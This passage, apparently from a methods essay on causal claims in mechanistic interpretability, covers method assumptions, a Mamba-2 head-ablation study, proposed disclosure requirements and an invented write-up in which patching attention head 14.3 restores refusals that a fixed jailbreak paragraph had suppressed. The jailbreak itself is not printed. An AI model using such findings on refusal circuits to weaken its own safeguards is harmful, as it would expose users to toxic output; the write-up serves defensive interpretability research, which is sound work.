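| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch works only through the proposed pathway, and the circuit is complete | The effect may pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's basic units | A feature can affect behaviour even if another SAE would divide the activations differently |
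| Causal abstraction, including DAS | Interchange accuracy | The search found a real match between algorithm and network | Training may have produced a match that doesn't reflect how the network works |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it | A null result may mean that the information is spread out |

Researchers can test an assumption with a score if they design the score to do so. Lin and Liu say that Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in their paper on GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, should have stated the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues did test this assumption with their completeness criterion, but they did not present it as a condition of their causal claim.

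Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, show how to test whether a set of components is the only one that matters. They studied the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier word. They used two rules to choose heads that respond to the marker at the start of a text, and the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Ablating either set made the model much worse at predicting line breaks, raising its loss by 6.8 or 7.3 more than ablating random sets of the same size.

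The 13 shared heads could have been responsible for both effects, so Jiang and Zhang ablated only the heads unique to each set. The loss still rose by 6.6 and 1.7 more than with random sets. Each rule had therefore found a set of heads that matters, but not the only one. This check took only two more ablations, and it justifies writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

### Five disclosure requirements

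Lin and Liu propose that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim about association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that identifies the cause, such as activation patching under stated assumptions.
3. The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
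4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Researchers who see interpretability as engineering might object that it does not need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, so researchers can report engineering results without it. This seems fair, although an engineer who says that an edit will reduce harmful answers is also making a causal claim.

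The proposal doesn't impose a particular theory of causation. Researchers only have to state the assumptions their experiments already depend on. This is the reply to those who may think it is too early for formal rules.

Authors may also paste in standard paragraphs without thinking about them. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones, and they offer templates for each method. This is their weakest reply, because their own coders often disagreed about what counts as disclosure, and reviewers may too. Templates could make the problem worse by supplying the standard paragraphs. The fourth requirement offers the best protection, because a test result is harder to fake than a list of assumptions.

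Lan and colleagues want to supplement peer review with a public platform where researchers can post critiques, failed replications and partial results at any time. They also want systems that track which arguments each claim depends on, so that if an assumption turns out to be false, readers can see which claims it affects.

### A model write-up

A paper usually makes several claims, and some may be much better supported than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore evaluates the evidence for each claim in its stated setting instead of grading the paper as a whole. The following write-up does the same for one invented patching result.

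A developer's model refuses toxic requests, but often complies when a fixed jailbreak paragraph comes before the request. The team wants to know where to build a defence. It uses 200 pairs of prompts, each a request with and without the jailbreak, to pick out one attention head, 14.3. It then tests this head on 400 new pairs.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Deciding whether to build a trial defence at head 14.3 |
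| Claim | Restoring the head's normal output makes the model refuse more than half of the toxic requests on which this jailbreak works |
| Estimand | μ = E[R(x′, do(h = h(x)))], where x is the plain request, x′ is the same request with the jailbreak, h is the head's output, and R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The average is over toxic requests that the model refuses without the jailbreak and answers with it |
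| Intervention | Copy the head's output at the last token of the prompt from the plain run into the jailbroken run. The model always picks its most likely next token |
| Result | The model refused 248 of 400 requests, or 62% (95% confidence interval 55% to 69%). None of 50 other randomly chosen heads restored more than 9% of refusals. Copying the jailbroken value into the plain run stopped only 6% of refusals |
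| Assumptions | (1) The 400 requests are a random sample of those the defence will face. (2) The language model that labels refusals is accurate; people agreed with it on 97 of 100 answers. (3) The patch works through a pathway that the model normally uses. When later neurons were held within their usual range, the rate fell only to 57% |
| What would refute the claim | A new random sample of such requests for which the whole confidence interval is below 50% |
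| Not tested | What in the request the head responds to, what information its output carries, how later layers turn that output into a refusal, and whether other groups of heads would work as well. Other jailbreaks and models are also untested |

The claim needs only the first two assumptions. The third matters if someone uses the result as evidence of how the model normally refuses. It is also the hardest to confirm, because an unusual pathway can stay within the normal range. Using the result in a real defence would also require another way to work out the right value, because there won't be a run without the jailbreak to copy from.

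The confidence interval comes from a formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* for scores between 0 and 1. With n independent tests and an accepted error rate of δ, the margin on each side is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For n = 400 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would need 738 tests. The formula is valid only if the team fixes the number of tests in advance. If the team checks results as they arrive and stops when they look good, it needs an interval that remains valid however often it checks. The simplest such interval is wide. In the paper's test of a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, this interval required 1,875 samples to show that patching recovered at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average, while a method that adapts to how much the scores vary required only 102.

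The write-up specifies the intervention because even its strength can change the result. In another of the paper's experiments, a compressed network that recognises handwritten digits matched the original on 99.0% of tests when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in how the team chose the head. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that their main intervals likewise treat the chosen heads as fixed. The team could repeat its search on 100 resampled versions of the first 200 pairs and report how often it finds head 14.3.

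For whole circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) recommends reporting the average overlap between circuits found in this way. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In its experiments, overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks.

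More data would reduce only what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls estimation error. Even with a narrow confidence interval, another explanation may fit equally well, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about.

The next table sets an overstated account of the same result beside a corrected one.

| Overstated | Corrected | Reason for the change |
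|---|---|---|
| "We found the refusal head." | "We found a head whose normal output is often enough to restore refusal." | The model usually still refuses when this head has its jailbroken value, so other components can also produce refusals |
| "The head encodes toxicity." | "We did not test what the head responds to." | It might respond to group names or to rude words |
| "Jailbreaks work by switching this head off." | "Restoring this head's output undid one jailbreak in 62% of cases." | The team tested a single jailbreak, and changing this head alone rarely stopped refusals |
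| "Repairing the head will make the model safe." | "The head is a reasonable place to try a defence." | Nobody has built the defence or checked whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests |

An abstract has no room for the full write-up, but one sentence can include the most important limits: "In this model, restoring one attention head's normal output brought back refusal for 62% of the toxic requests on which a known jailbreak had worked (95% interval 55% to 69%)."
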